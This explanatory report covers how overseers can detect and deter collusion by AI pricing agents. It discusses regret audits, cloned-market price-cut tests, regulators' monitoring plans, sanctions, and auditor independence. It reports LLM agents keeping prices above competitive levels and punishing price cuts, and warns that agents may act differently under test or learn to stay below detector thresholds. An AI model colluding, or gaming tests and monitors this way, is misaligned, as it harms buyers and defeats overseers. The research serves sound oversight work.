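This version is called calibrated regret. A simpler version compares the seller's earnings with those from the best single price over the whole period, but it can miss collusion by a seller who knows something about demand. Hartline and colleagues give an example, scaled up here to dollars, in which two sellers have costs of $10 and $20. Shoppers value each product at between $0 and $100. The first seller can recognise shoppers who value both products at $50 or less, and charges them $30. She charges everyone else $66, the same as her rival.

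This earns her about $17.80 per shopper, slightly more than the $17.73 she could get from the best single price, so she passes the simpler test. But she would earn $19.11 if she charged $60 whenever she now charges $66. Calibrated regret includes this missed profit because it is measured against what she could earn by changing one price and keeping the other.

#### What the auditor needs

The auditor needs a log of the prices the seller charged, the quantities it sold, and the probability with which its algorithm chose each possible price, but not the algorithm's code or any records from rivals. The auditor uses the probabilities to estimate how much the seller would have sold at prices it rarely charged. Suppose the algorithm has a one in ten chance of choosing $21 each day. In one month it chooses $21 on three days, and the seller sells 50 chargers on each. The auditor multiplies those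 150 sales by ten, and estimates that the seller would have sold 1,500 chargers if it had charged $21 all month.

The auditor then adds a margin of error to the estimated regret. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target the regulator set in advance. A seller that provides too little data fails even if it is innocent, so sellers have to produce the evidence that clears them.

In the 2024 design, a seller's algorithm had to try every possible price occasionally. Hartline, Wang and Zhang drop this requirement and make a pessimistic assumption about untested prices instead. If a seller never tried $21, the auditor assumes the seller could have sold as many chargers at $21 as at the next lower price it tried. They also suggest estimating the algorithm's probability of choosing each price from how often the seller charged it, which works if the algorithm changes slowly. This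 could help with language-model agents, which typically output a single price and not the odds of every alternative. But auditors cannot yet reliably tell from the data whether an algorithm is changing slowly enough.

The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. Suppose there are five possible prices, and the algorithm gives each at least a 2% chance in every round. Under the formula in the 2024 paper, about 360 million rounds are guaranteed to be enough to reduce the margin of error to 5% of the highest price with 95% confidence, though fewer may be enough in practice. A round can be as short as one shopper's visit, but the twenty charger sellers sell only 10,000 units a month between them. Hartline and colleagues consider the audit more suitable for online markets with very frequent transactions.

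#### Who could pass or fail wrongly

A colluding seller could pass the audit by pretending to have higher costs, because the auditor uses whichever cost in a plausible range makes the regret smallest. If the charger seller's cost might be $20.50, both 500 sales at $22 and 1,500 sales at $21 would earn $750, so the $500 of regret disappears. In simulations by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, sellers whose algorithms had learned to charge high prices showed high regret when the auditor had a precise estimate of their costs, but low regret when the range was too wide. An auditor would therefore need invoices or similar evidence of costs, and regulators could make pricing-software firms log the costs their customers enter.

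The audit also has to cover every seller. A rival can manipulate a seller's algorithm into charging too much even when that seller has almost no calibrated regret, so an auditor who checked only the manipulated seller would find nothing. The missed profit shows up in the rival's records instead. Hartline and colleagues point out that two sellers cannot both have negligible calibrated regret while keeping prices above the competitive level.

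Some sellers would fail the audit without having agreed to anything. A seller might be bad at setting prices, or she might stay at $22 because she expects a discount to start a price war. The audit holds her rivals' prices fixed, so it counts the discount as a missed opportunity even if she is right. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

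The audit would almost require that. Hartline and colleagues reply that known algorithms can achieve low calibrated regret whatever their rivals do, so every seller could comply. Lawmakers could then make failing the audit an offence in itself, as they do with some other business practices. This would remove the need to prove an agreement, but it would be a substantial change to the law. The evidence for it comes from mathematical proofs and simulations rather than trials in real markets.

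### Testing how agents respond to a price cut

An overseer can also put the agents in a simulated market and see how they react when one of them cuts its price. Many economists define collusion by this reaction. A cartel lasts if its members punish anyone who cheats, because the punishment makes cheating unprofitable.

In an influential early study, first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models, including GPT-4, kept prices above the competitive level. According to Tran and Yu, Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by checking whether each firm's price followed its rival's previous price, reading what the agents wrote about their plans, and restarting agents with different plans in their notes. The agents wrote about wanting to avoid price wars.

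Tran and Yu argue that this doesn't prove punishment. When a rival cuts its price, a firm that seeks only current profit will usually cut its own price too, to avoid losing too many customers. In their simulated market, such a firm follows a cut by 29% to 44%. They also ran an agent whose only goal was current profit, and its prices followed its rival's in much the same way as in the earlier study.

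In their own test, they make two copies of a running market, including the agents' histories and the random numbers the simulation will use. In one copy, they force an agent to cut its price by 10% for one period. If both agents were charging 1.81, that agent now charges 1.63. A rival that drops to 1.63 in the next period has matched the cut in full, which is more than current profit alone would justify. They then add up the first agent's profits over the next few periods to see whether the cut was profitable. To check the test, they ran it on agents instructed to punish price cuts, and it generally detected them.

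Of the nine untrained pricing agents Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, which it did by matching them in full. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Several other models also charged high prices, apparently because they were influenced by the size of the numbers in their instructions. When Tran and Yu changed the currency so that every amount was ten times larger, these models' prices changed relative to the competitive level, although the market was otherwise the same. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. The open models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but did not retaliate.

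Tran and Yu trained two sets of small models by trial and error, one against a rival that copied the model's last price and the other against a rival that often undercut it. They then paired each model with a copy of itself. The most important result for an overseer is that some pairs in both sets charged about twice their costs and made about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

| Training rival | Profit (competitive level = 1) | Response to a 10% price cut | Effect on the profit of the firm that cut |
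|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the model's last price | 1.50 | None | Gained 0.39 of one period's competitive profit |
| Often undercut the model | 1.49 | Matched in full | Lost 0.18 of one period's competitive profit |

Only the second pair was enforcing its high prices, but an outsider would see two firms charging the same steady price in both cases. No statistical analysis of those prices could tell the pairs apart, because the prices never changed. A regret audit should fail both pairs, since either firm would have earned more from a lower price if its rival had kept its price unchanged.

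Whether the distinction between colluding and misreading the market matters depends on what the overseer has to prove. Buyers overpay by the same amount in either market, so the distinction makes no difference under a law that requires sellers to pass a regret audit. If the overseer has to show that sellers are deterring one another from competing, it needs evidence of how they would respond to a price cut. The remedy may also differ. Agents that misread the market may need better software, while a cartel will persist until someone makes cheating on it profitable again. Earlier reports that reasoning models collude should also be checked for this distinction if they rely on prices alone.

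These experiments do not show how common enforcement is among the agents now trading. The trained models were small, and even those that had faced the undercutting rival enforced high prices in only four of nine training runs. Their enforcement was weak, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The test also changes the price for only one period, so it could miss agents that punish only large or repeated cuts.

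A regulator could copy the agents only if their owners or developers cooperated. Running the models need not be expensive. Tran and Yu spent about $245 on access to OpenAI's models, although they ran the others on their own server. Copies of the OpenAI models were hard to keep identical. Before any price cut, they gave the same answer only 23% to 45% of the time, which made the results less precise.

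An agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. Hartline and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars passed emissions tests because their software hid how they performed on the road. They add that a pricing agent can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test. Testing agents one at a time can also miss how they behave together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues note in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that groups may behave in ways that their members' individual properties do not predict. For example, Tran and Yu trained models against a rival that undercut their prices. The models learned only to match the rival's price cuts, but when copies were paired with each other, this was enough to enforce high prices in some pairs.

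If an overseer can't copy the agents, it can look for price cuts that happen for unrelated reasons. For example, one charger seller may close down and sell off its stock at $18. If the others match it and return to $22 once the stock is gone, their response is some evidence of how they would treat a cheat. This evidence is weaker than a controlled test would provide, because demand or costs may have changed in the same week.

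### What regulators can monitor now

Financial regulators already receive enormous amounts of data. According to the speech *Composing the future*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) receives over 8 billion transaction reports a year, as well as 400 million order-book messages and 53 million derivatives reports a day. A misconduct screen that wrongly flagged only one order-book message in a million would still give investigators 400 false alerts a day.

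The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that the regulator was "exploring" agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up the monitoring of wholesale markets, where professional firms trade with one another. He put the FCA's data at a billion rows a day. In October 2026, the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

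The National Law Review (2026) adds that the first responder will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions, leaving staff more time for complex cases. Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* reports that people will remain central to regulatory decisions. These are announced plans, and none of the accounts reports how much misconduct the first responder catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

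Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) already uses its Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool to scan data on public-sector tenders for patterns that may indicate a cartel. Procurement is a sensible place to start because the records show who bid what under known rules. The CMA says that such technology "complements, rather than replaces" legal and economic analysis, so the tool's flags are a starting point for investigators. The National Law Review gives no accuracy figures for the tool. The CMA also plans to develop agentic AI to detect harm to consumers on a large scale.

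Existing systems could miss new forms of manipulation that emerge unintentionally when several agents interact, according to a report summarised by Mondaq. A screen built to find traders who place false orders might not flag ten agents whose orders are individually ordinary but together push up a price.

Even the companies that run agents struggle to monitor them. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that no mature infrastructure for this exists yet. Recording every step an agent takes is expensive, and the records are scattered among companies that don't share them. Someone with relevant expertise then has to review the alerts. An outside overseer faces the same problems and also has to persuade or compel the companies to hand over their data.

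Srikumar and Nguyen suggest monitoring high-stakes agents more closely and using light checks to decide where to run thorough ones. Anthropic used this approach to detect policy violations in its models' output. Running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on suspicious cases reduced the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. An overseer could similarly run a simple price screen, then a regret audit or a controlled test on the sellers it flags.

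They also point to network security, where firms save money by recording perhaps one packet of data in 1,000. Sampling this way would work badly for detecting misconduct that involves several actions. If an overseer kept a random one in 1,000 of all agents' actions, it would have only a one-in-a-million chance of keeping both a false buy order and the sale that profited from it. It would do better to choose one owner in 1,000 and keep everything that owner's agents did, provided it knew which agents belonged to whom.

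## Sanctions that make misconduct unprofitable

Suppose the overseer has established that the twenty charger sellers are colluding. They might well ignore a warning letter, because each would still keep its extra $1,000 a month. To stop them, the overseer has to threaten a loss that is large and likely enough to outweigh the gain.

### The deterrence condition

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, state the condition as:

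p × S ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from misconduct in a given period, p is the chance that the overseer catches and penalises the seller in that period, and S is what the seller then loses. If Δπ is $1,000 a month and S is $5,000, p must be at least 0.2. If the overseer catches and penalises the seller in only one month in twenty, S must be at least $20,000. Since p covers every step from tracing the seller to collecting the money, it is lower than the chance of detection alone.

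The gain from misconduct and the chance of a penalty have to cover the same period. If each seller gains $12,000 a year, an overseer that investigates once a year and succeeds one time in five would need to take $60,000 from each seller when it succeeds to offset that gain.

False alarms weaken deterrence too. If the overseer fines colluders in 20% of months and honest sellers in 5%, a seller who stops colluding reduces its chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points. The fine then has to be about $6,700 to make collusion unprofitable. The overseer can raise the fine to that level, but each mistake then costs an honest seller more. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) warns that very harsh sanctions could also make agents avoid legitimate cooperation.

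How the penalty changes with the price also matters. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines did not affect the price a cartel eventually settled on. A fixed fine is the same at $22 as at $25, so sellers who have decided to risk it may as well charge whatever earns them most. Damages based on the overcharge did lower the price in the model. If p is 0.2, damages of five times the overcharge cancel the expected gain at any price.

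### Penalties that outlast the agent

An AI agent has no savings to lose, and its owner can replace it cheaply. Idowu and colleagues list sanctions that an overseer could apply to the agent itself. A developer could penalise it during training, or a platform could take away its tools and communication channels. The platform could also restrict it to low-value trades, suspend it or ban it permanently. But a developer could change 1% of a banned model's parameters and relaunch it under a new name. If that costs $10, S is $10 plus any sales lost in the meantime, and even certain detection would deter little misconduct.

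The loss therefore has to fall on the principal. One way is to require each seller to deposit $5,000 with a neutral third party before its agent starts trading. The seller loses the money if the overseer finds misconduct, and can't get it back by deleting the agent. The third party should keep the deposit for some months after a seller leaves, because evidence may emerge late. At an interest rate of 6%, tying up $5,000 costs an honest seller $25 a month. A business that takes in $11,000 a month can afford that, but the expense could discourage someone who sells a few items from home.

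Making principals legally liable lets the overseer pursue their other property without requiring honest sellers to pay anything in advance. But a principal can put the agent in a company that owns almost nothing. If the overseer can recover only $2,000, p has to rise to 0.5. Penalties on individuals partly solve this problem. Idowu and colleagues describe an Australian waste-disposal cartel in which the court fined one company A$30 million and banned the former chief executives of both firms from managing companies for five years. The bans would also apply at any new company.

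Exclusion works in a similar way if the marketplace bans the principal and all of her future agents. To enforce the ban, the marketplace needs a registry that lets it recognise her when she returns. A seller with thousands of good reviews loses much more from a ban than a new seller with no reputation, who could presumably earn a normal profit elsewhere and so loses little beyond the collusive profit. Marketplaces might therefore ask newcomers for deposits and rely more on exclusion for established sellers.

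### Escalating fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether fines would stop AI agents from dividing up a market. They adapted a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms make two products. In each round, an agent for each firm decides how much of each product to make. In this setup, called Cournot competition, the price falls as the two firms' total output rises.

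In Lin and colleagues' version, each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. Each product's price is $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it that the two firms make. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, with each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round, $356 more than by competing.

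Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The agents could not communicate. They saw the last 30 rounds of prices, output and profits, and wrote notes for themselves to use in later rounds.

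Under the first regime, the agents tried to maximise profit. Under a second, their instructions also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and mentioned that someone might be monitoring them. The third regime replaced this written prohibition with monitoring and penalties.

#### The detector and the enforcer

The detector used fixed thresholds and no AI model. It looked for firms that changed their output in the same direction at the same time, firms whose output stayed unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrated on one product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to avoid false alarms, accepting that the detector would miss some collusion in the early rounds.

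The detector passed suspicious cases to a separate enforcer, which could take only the steps listed in a rulebook published before the first round. The enforcer recorded each step in an append-only log.

| Status | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | The firm loses 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200 | Better conduct ends the fine or earns credits that reduce it |
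| Suspended | The firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

A firm earned a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market became less divided. It could use the credit to lower its fine by one level, for example from 75% to 35%. Before every round, each agent received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

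The fine gives an agent a reason to stop dividing the market only if competing will end the fine. A 35% fine alone doesn't change which output earns the most in the current round, because it takes the same share of earnings at any output. But a firm that divides the market and pays the fine keeps $1,170 of its $1,800, less than the $1,444 it could earn by competing without a fine.

#### What happened to collusion

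Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The tier depends on how much more specialised the firms were, and how much more each product was concentrated in one firm's hands, than under competition. Complete division of the example market counts as severe.

| Result | No governance | Written prohibition | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
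| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition had little effect on average. It raised the mean tier for GPT-5 Mini playing against itself from 2.93 to 3.60 and lowered Grok-4 Fast's from 3.20 to 2.40. Monitoring and penalties lowered the tier in all six pairings. If penalties made no difference, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

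The threat of a fine alone was rarely enough to deter misconduct. The enforcer took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. One GPT-5 Mini firm was still under a 100% penalty in round 25, after paying more than $3,000 in fines. Most agents seem to have colluded first and changed their behaviour after the enforcer intervened.

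#### Why buyers may have gained less

The largest doubt concerns the outcome measure. The collusion tier consists of concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the detector penalised, so an agent could improve its tier without giving buyers a better price.

In the example market, suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. Neither firm specialises or dominates a product, so the run scores tier 0. But total output is the same as when the firms divide the market, and buyers still pay $70. Each firm earns $1,500, which is more than it would earn by competing. The detector might flag the firms' output as suspiciously similar, but the collusion tier would not change. Total profit did fall by 16% under monitoring and penalties, which suggests that competition increased, although the fines may account for some of the fall.

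It is also unclear how much the fines contributed. The notices included advice to diversify across products, which is how an agent gets a lower tier. The written prohibition also mentioned specialisation, so advice alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the prohibition didn't give each agent an update on its conduct every round, as the notices did. Sending the same notices without fines would separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines.

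Real markets would give agents more ways to escape sanctions. The simulation had only two firms, no new competitors and no private communication channels. Newer models have replaced the three tested, and a more capable agent might learn to stay just below the detector's thresholds. The program deducted every fine automatically, and no owner could delete a fined agent or move the money elsewhere. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how to collect penalties from real sellers.

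### Warnings, damages and an extra competitor

Garra compared three remedies in a different simulated market, where two agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for similar products. Each run lasted 300 periods, and Garra measured average prices over the last 50. The competitive price was 1.473, and a monopolist controlling both firms would have charged 1.925.

The agents received one of two instructions, both to maximise long-run profit. The cautious one added that they should avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the other that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. Without any remedy, prices were above the competitive level in all seven runs with the cautious instruction, but in only two of seven with the other. The table shows how each remedy affected the agents with the cautious instruction.

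| Remedy | Average price | Position between the competitive price (0) and the monopoly price (1) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the instructions | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Added seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The agents were warned that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. This warning worked better than the written prohibition in the Cournot experiment, but prices still ended up too high in six of the seven runs.

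To calculate damages, a program kept a running total of each firm's overcharges, with older ones counting for less. It multiplied this total by a chance of detection that rose when prices stayed high, and subtracted the result from the firm's profit each period. The agents didn't know the formula. Garra searched their notes for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, so they were apparently just responding to lower profits.

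These damages were too small to satisfy the deterrence condition. Under Garra's formulas, two sellers that both stayed at 1.73 would each earn about 31.2 per period before damages, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. The damages would eventually take about 5.2 of the extra 8.9. The sellers would have done best by jointly charging about 1.65, yet the average price fell to 1.508. The condition describes a seller who calculates correctly, but these agents may have overreacted to falling profits. There were only seven runs, so chance could also have contributed.

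Agents might respond less to real fines, which usually arrive months or years after the misconduct. Garra's agents saw the last 100 periods of market history, and an agent with a similar memory might never connect a late fine with the prices that caused it. The principal can make that connection and change the agent's instructions, which is another reason to fine her.

The added seller had the largest effect. It set random prices close to the original competitive price and did not try to undercut anyone. An extra competitor lowers prices even without collusion, so Garra recalculated the competitive price as about 1.389. The agents' prices still ended up below it, which suggests that they were charging less than was good for their own profits.

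A regulator can't simply create a new seller with stock to sell, but it can make entry easier. Idowu and colleagues cite research on the French mobile market, where three operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched their own low-cost brands.

Garra's ranking of the remedies is tentative because the study used one model and its significance tests compared the two instructions under each remedy, rather than each remedy with no remedy.

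### Rewards for informers

An overseer can also raise p by persuading a colluder to confess. Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess and provide evidence escapes the fine, and later ones may get a discount. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

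Leniency can work even if confessions are rare. Suppose the overseer has a 5% chance each month of catching the charger sellers on its own. With a fine of $5,000, the expected loss is $250, so collusion is profitable. Suppose also that each of the twenty sellers has a 1% chance of confessing in any month. The chance that at least one confesses is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), which raises the total chance of exposure to about 22%. The expected loss for a seller who stays silent rises to about $1,100, slightly more than the gain from colluding.

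A marketplace could offer the same deal to agents that hand over their logs. It could also employ agents whose only job is to look for collusion, or pay a bounty to trading agents that report each other. Idowu and colleagues point out that such reports can deter collusion even if they are imperfect, as long as they make exposure more likely.

In 2023, Banerjee proposed a rule that protects agents that leave a cartel. Suppose a charger seller cuts its price to $21 and the others punish it by dropping to $18. The overseer would make up the seller's lost revenue. If everyone knows this in advance, the threat of punishment no longer deters price cuts, and in theory the overseer never has to pay.

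Rewards also give agents a reason to lie. In Chen and colleagues' prediction-market simulation, paying a monitor for each report led to more wrongly settled contracts. Paying only for reports the overseer has verified would help, but an agent's account of its own behaviour is hard to verify.

Bounties can also be too generous. If the other nineteen sellers pay $5,000 each and the informer receives 30%, she makes $28,500, which could tempt someone to organise a cartel in order to report it. The overseer could refuse rewards to organisers. Some agents also have no arrangement to reveal, such as the trained models in Tran and Yu's experiment that charged high prices but ignored a rival's price cut.

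### Halting the whole market

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading when prices fall too far. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in the speech *Agents of change* whether markets might need something similar to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The speech, given on 30 June, did not propose a specific rule. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation for central banks, on simulations to find which features of agents make them all buy or sell together.

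A trading halt protects the market but doesn't make misconduct unprofitable. A trader who has already made $180 from a false order keeps the money when the exchange stops trading, while honest traders have to wait. A halt would also be useless against the charger sellers, whose prices never change suddenly.

Halts are better suited to mistakes. If thousands of agents share a model and all start selling because of the same error, no one is trying to profit, so the threat of a fine won't stop them. A halt gives their owners time to intervene. The exchange still has to choose the trigger carefully, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins.

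### Exclusion through shared records

Traders can also punish a cheat by refusing to deal with her, but they need to know who has cheated. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how medieval merchants could have managed this. Merchants from distant towns met at fairs such as those in Champagne, and a judge there could not seize the goods of someone who had gone home.

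If every merchant knew everyone's history, the next person to meet a cheat could punish him, and nobody would need a judge. In a large community, it is too expensive to keep everyone informed. In the model, a judge keeps the records, and each trade has the following steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge to check whether the other has failed to pay an earlier judgment. Both then know who has checked.
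2. They trade, and each either keeps the agreement or cheats.
3. A trader who has been cheated can bring a complaint, but only if she paid for the check beforehand.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge records any refusal, and future partners who check will find it.

Suppose an honest trade is worth $100 to each side, while cheating an honest partner brings in $150. A check costs $10, a complaint costs $20, and damages are $80. Cheating earns $50 more than trading honestly but costs $80 in damages. The victim has a reason to complain because she spends $20 to receive $80. The cheat has a reason to pay the $80 if he expects to trade again soon, because even one future trade is worth $90 after the cost of the check.

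Someone who skips the check saves $10 but can't complain, so her partner can cheat her without consequences. In the model, she expects this and cheats too, and both earn nothing. Paying for the check is better as long as it costs less than the $100 from an honest trade.

But enforcing judgments may require a lower fee. If the check cost $30, a future trade would be worth only $70, and a cheat who expected to make just one more trade would rather leave than pay an $80 judgment. Milgrom and colleagues conclude that the costs of checking, complaining and settling disputes must be low compared with the value and frequency of trade.

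AI agents could make this kind of system practical for much smaller purchases. A shopper wouldn't pay $10 to check the seller of a $20 charger, but her agent might run the check automatically for a fraction of a cent.

The historical evidence for private enforcement is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie's *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* finds that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. This doesn't undermine the model's logic, but it makes the fairs a poor example of traders enforcing contracts without public authorities.

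Shared records are also designed to protect the people making a deal. Someone who bought a charger for $22 received what she ordered, so she has no broken agreement to complain about. A wholesaler that supplies the twenty sellers gains nothing by turning them away, even if it knows they are colluding. The overseer could use exclusion against the sellers only if it accepted complaints from outsiders and recorded its own findings. Other businesses would also need a reason to act on the record, such as a legal duty like the one Hadfield proposes for checking an agent's registration.

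## Separating rule-making, monitoring, enforcement and judging

Suppose the marketplace itself writes the rules for sellers, searches the sales records, fines the charger sellers and hears their objections. It can act quickly, but it also earns an extra $2,000 a month in commission while the price stays at $22. If it clears the twenty sellers, outsiders cannot tell whether it investigated properly or protected its income.

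Separation of roles means giving rule-making, monitoring, enforcement and judging to bodies that do not control one another. This takes time and money, and combining some roles in one body does much more harm than combining others.

### Which roles conflict

A marketplace that also sells its own products competes with the sellers it polices. If it sells a charger at $21.50, it benefits when the twenty other sellers stay at $22, and it has a reason to suspend an honest newcomer who charges $20. It can also use other sellers' records to decide what to stock. The European Commission investigated Amazon over this use of data, and in December 2022 accepted its promise not to use other sellers' non-public data in its own retail business, though Amazon remained both operator and seller.

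A developer that audits its own pricing agent may lose customers if it reports a problem. If the twenty sellers each pay $50 a month for the agent, a finding of collusion puts $1,000 a month at risk, and the sellers may have bought the agent because it keeps prices high. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) warns that agents may also serve "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms or advertisers. A developer in that position would be checking whether the agent had favoured the developer's own interests. Its tests are still useful because it has the best access to the agent, but an outsider needs to be able to repeat them.

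Hiring an outside auditor does not solve the problem if the seller chooses and pays her. Suppose she charges each of the twenty sellers $500 a year. If she reports one of them, she may lose all twenty as clients, along with the $10,000 a year they pay her. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

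A monitor that keeps the fines has a reason to accuse too many sellers. The screen described earlier flagged 18 colluders and 49 honest sellers. Fining all of them $5,000 each would bring in $335,000, including $245,000 from honest sellers. The monitor would lose most of that income if it investigated first. It would also lose income if the cartel broke up, so it might prefer a fine of $900 a month, which the colluders could pay out of their extra $1,000 and keep colluding. Paying fines into a public fund removes both incentives, but the monitor then needs another source of funding.

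The conflict is less obvious when a judge applies a rule she wrote. Suppose an official bans sellers from keeping prices "unreasonably aligned" for more than sixty days, and then hears the first case. The seller says the prices are aligned because all twenty shops use the same supplier. The official may decide the case by what she meant the rule to say, although the sellers had only the published words. She may also be reluctant to admit that she drafted it badly. This matters less for a precise rule, such as a spending cap, because there is little to interpret.

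### When a seller can buy the auditor's silence

A formally independent auditor may still take secret payments. Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) and published a fuller version of the model in 1986. The model has a principal who wants information, a supervisor who gathers it, and an agent whom the supervisor watches. "Principal" here means the supervisor's employer, not the owner of an AI agent. In the charger market, the three could be a competition authority, its auditor and a seller.

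Tirole gives the example of a factory where a worker makes parts and an engineer tests a sample, then reports the number of faulty ones to the owner, who cannot check them herself. If the worker cannot secretly pay the engineer, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage and cut the worker's pay when the engineer finds faults. The engineer then has no reason to lie. But once secret payments are possible, the worker can offer the engineer part of the money at stake for a clean report. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner has no other information about quality, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner is better off not hiring him.

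The way out is to make honest reporting worth more to the supervisor than silence. In a simplified form, this requires:

r + qF ≥ k(1 − q)L

The seller loses L if the auditor reports it, and the auditor receives a reward r for reporting. If the auditor stays silent, a second checker exposes the seller with probability q, and the auditor then loses F. The seller would pay at most (1 − q)L for the auditor's silence, because the bribe saves it nothing if the second checker finds the collusion anyway. Each dollar the seller spends on the bribe is worth k dollars to the auditor, and k is less than 1 if the bribe has to take an awkward form, such as an overpriced contract.

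Suppose the seller would lose its $5,000 deposit and k is 0.8. Without a second check, the authority has to offer the auditor at least $4,000 to report. Now suppose someone rechecks one audit in five, and an auditor caught staying silent loses $10,000. The largest bribe is then worth $3,200 to her and her expected penalty is $2,000, so a reward of $1,200 is enough.

A cartel can afford a much larger bribe than a single seller can. If one auditor's report would cost all twenty sellers their deposits, L is $100,000, and the necessary reward rises to $62,000 even with the recheck. Larger fines also raise the necessary reward, because sellers would pay more to keep the auditor silent.

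The condition assumes that the auditor can hide evidence but not invent it. If she can invent it, a $62,000 reward gives her a strong incentive to accuse honest sellers. She could also agree in advance with a seller to report it and pass the reward back. When k is 1 and nobody rechecks the audit, a reward large enough to rule out a bribe would, if passed back, cover the seller's whole loss, so the fine would no longer deter anyone.

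Cash bribes are fairly rare because they are easy to recognise. Tirole mentions defence contractors that instead give jobs to the officials who dealt with them. An auditor of AI agents might similarly receive free access to a model or next year's contract. Such favours depend on a lasting relationship, so Tirole suggests rotating supervisors, hiring outside firms for short periods and replacing discretion with fixed rules. The separate detector and enforcer in the Cournot experiment followed fixed rules.

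These precautions sacrifice knowledge, because a new auditor has to learn the business from scratch and a fixed rule stops an auditor from acting on anything its author did not foresee. Tirole also points out that the employer and the supervisor may side with each other against the person being supervised. For example, police and courts work together for years but deal with any one suspect only briefly.

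A seller can also pay the auditor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel add this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006), and find that the employer can ignore it if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. When monitoring is expensive, the employer also needs evidence that the auditor carried out the audit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

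Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The formal safeguards were strong. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could bar those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, and some auditors were apparently inventing readings.

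The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system, which had four parts:

1. Duflo and colleagues assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
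3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
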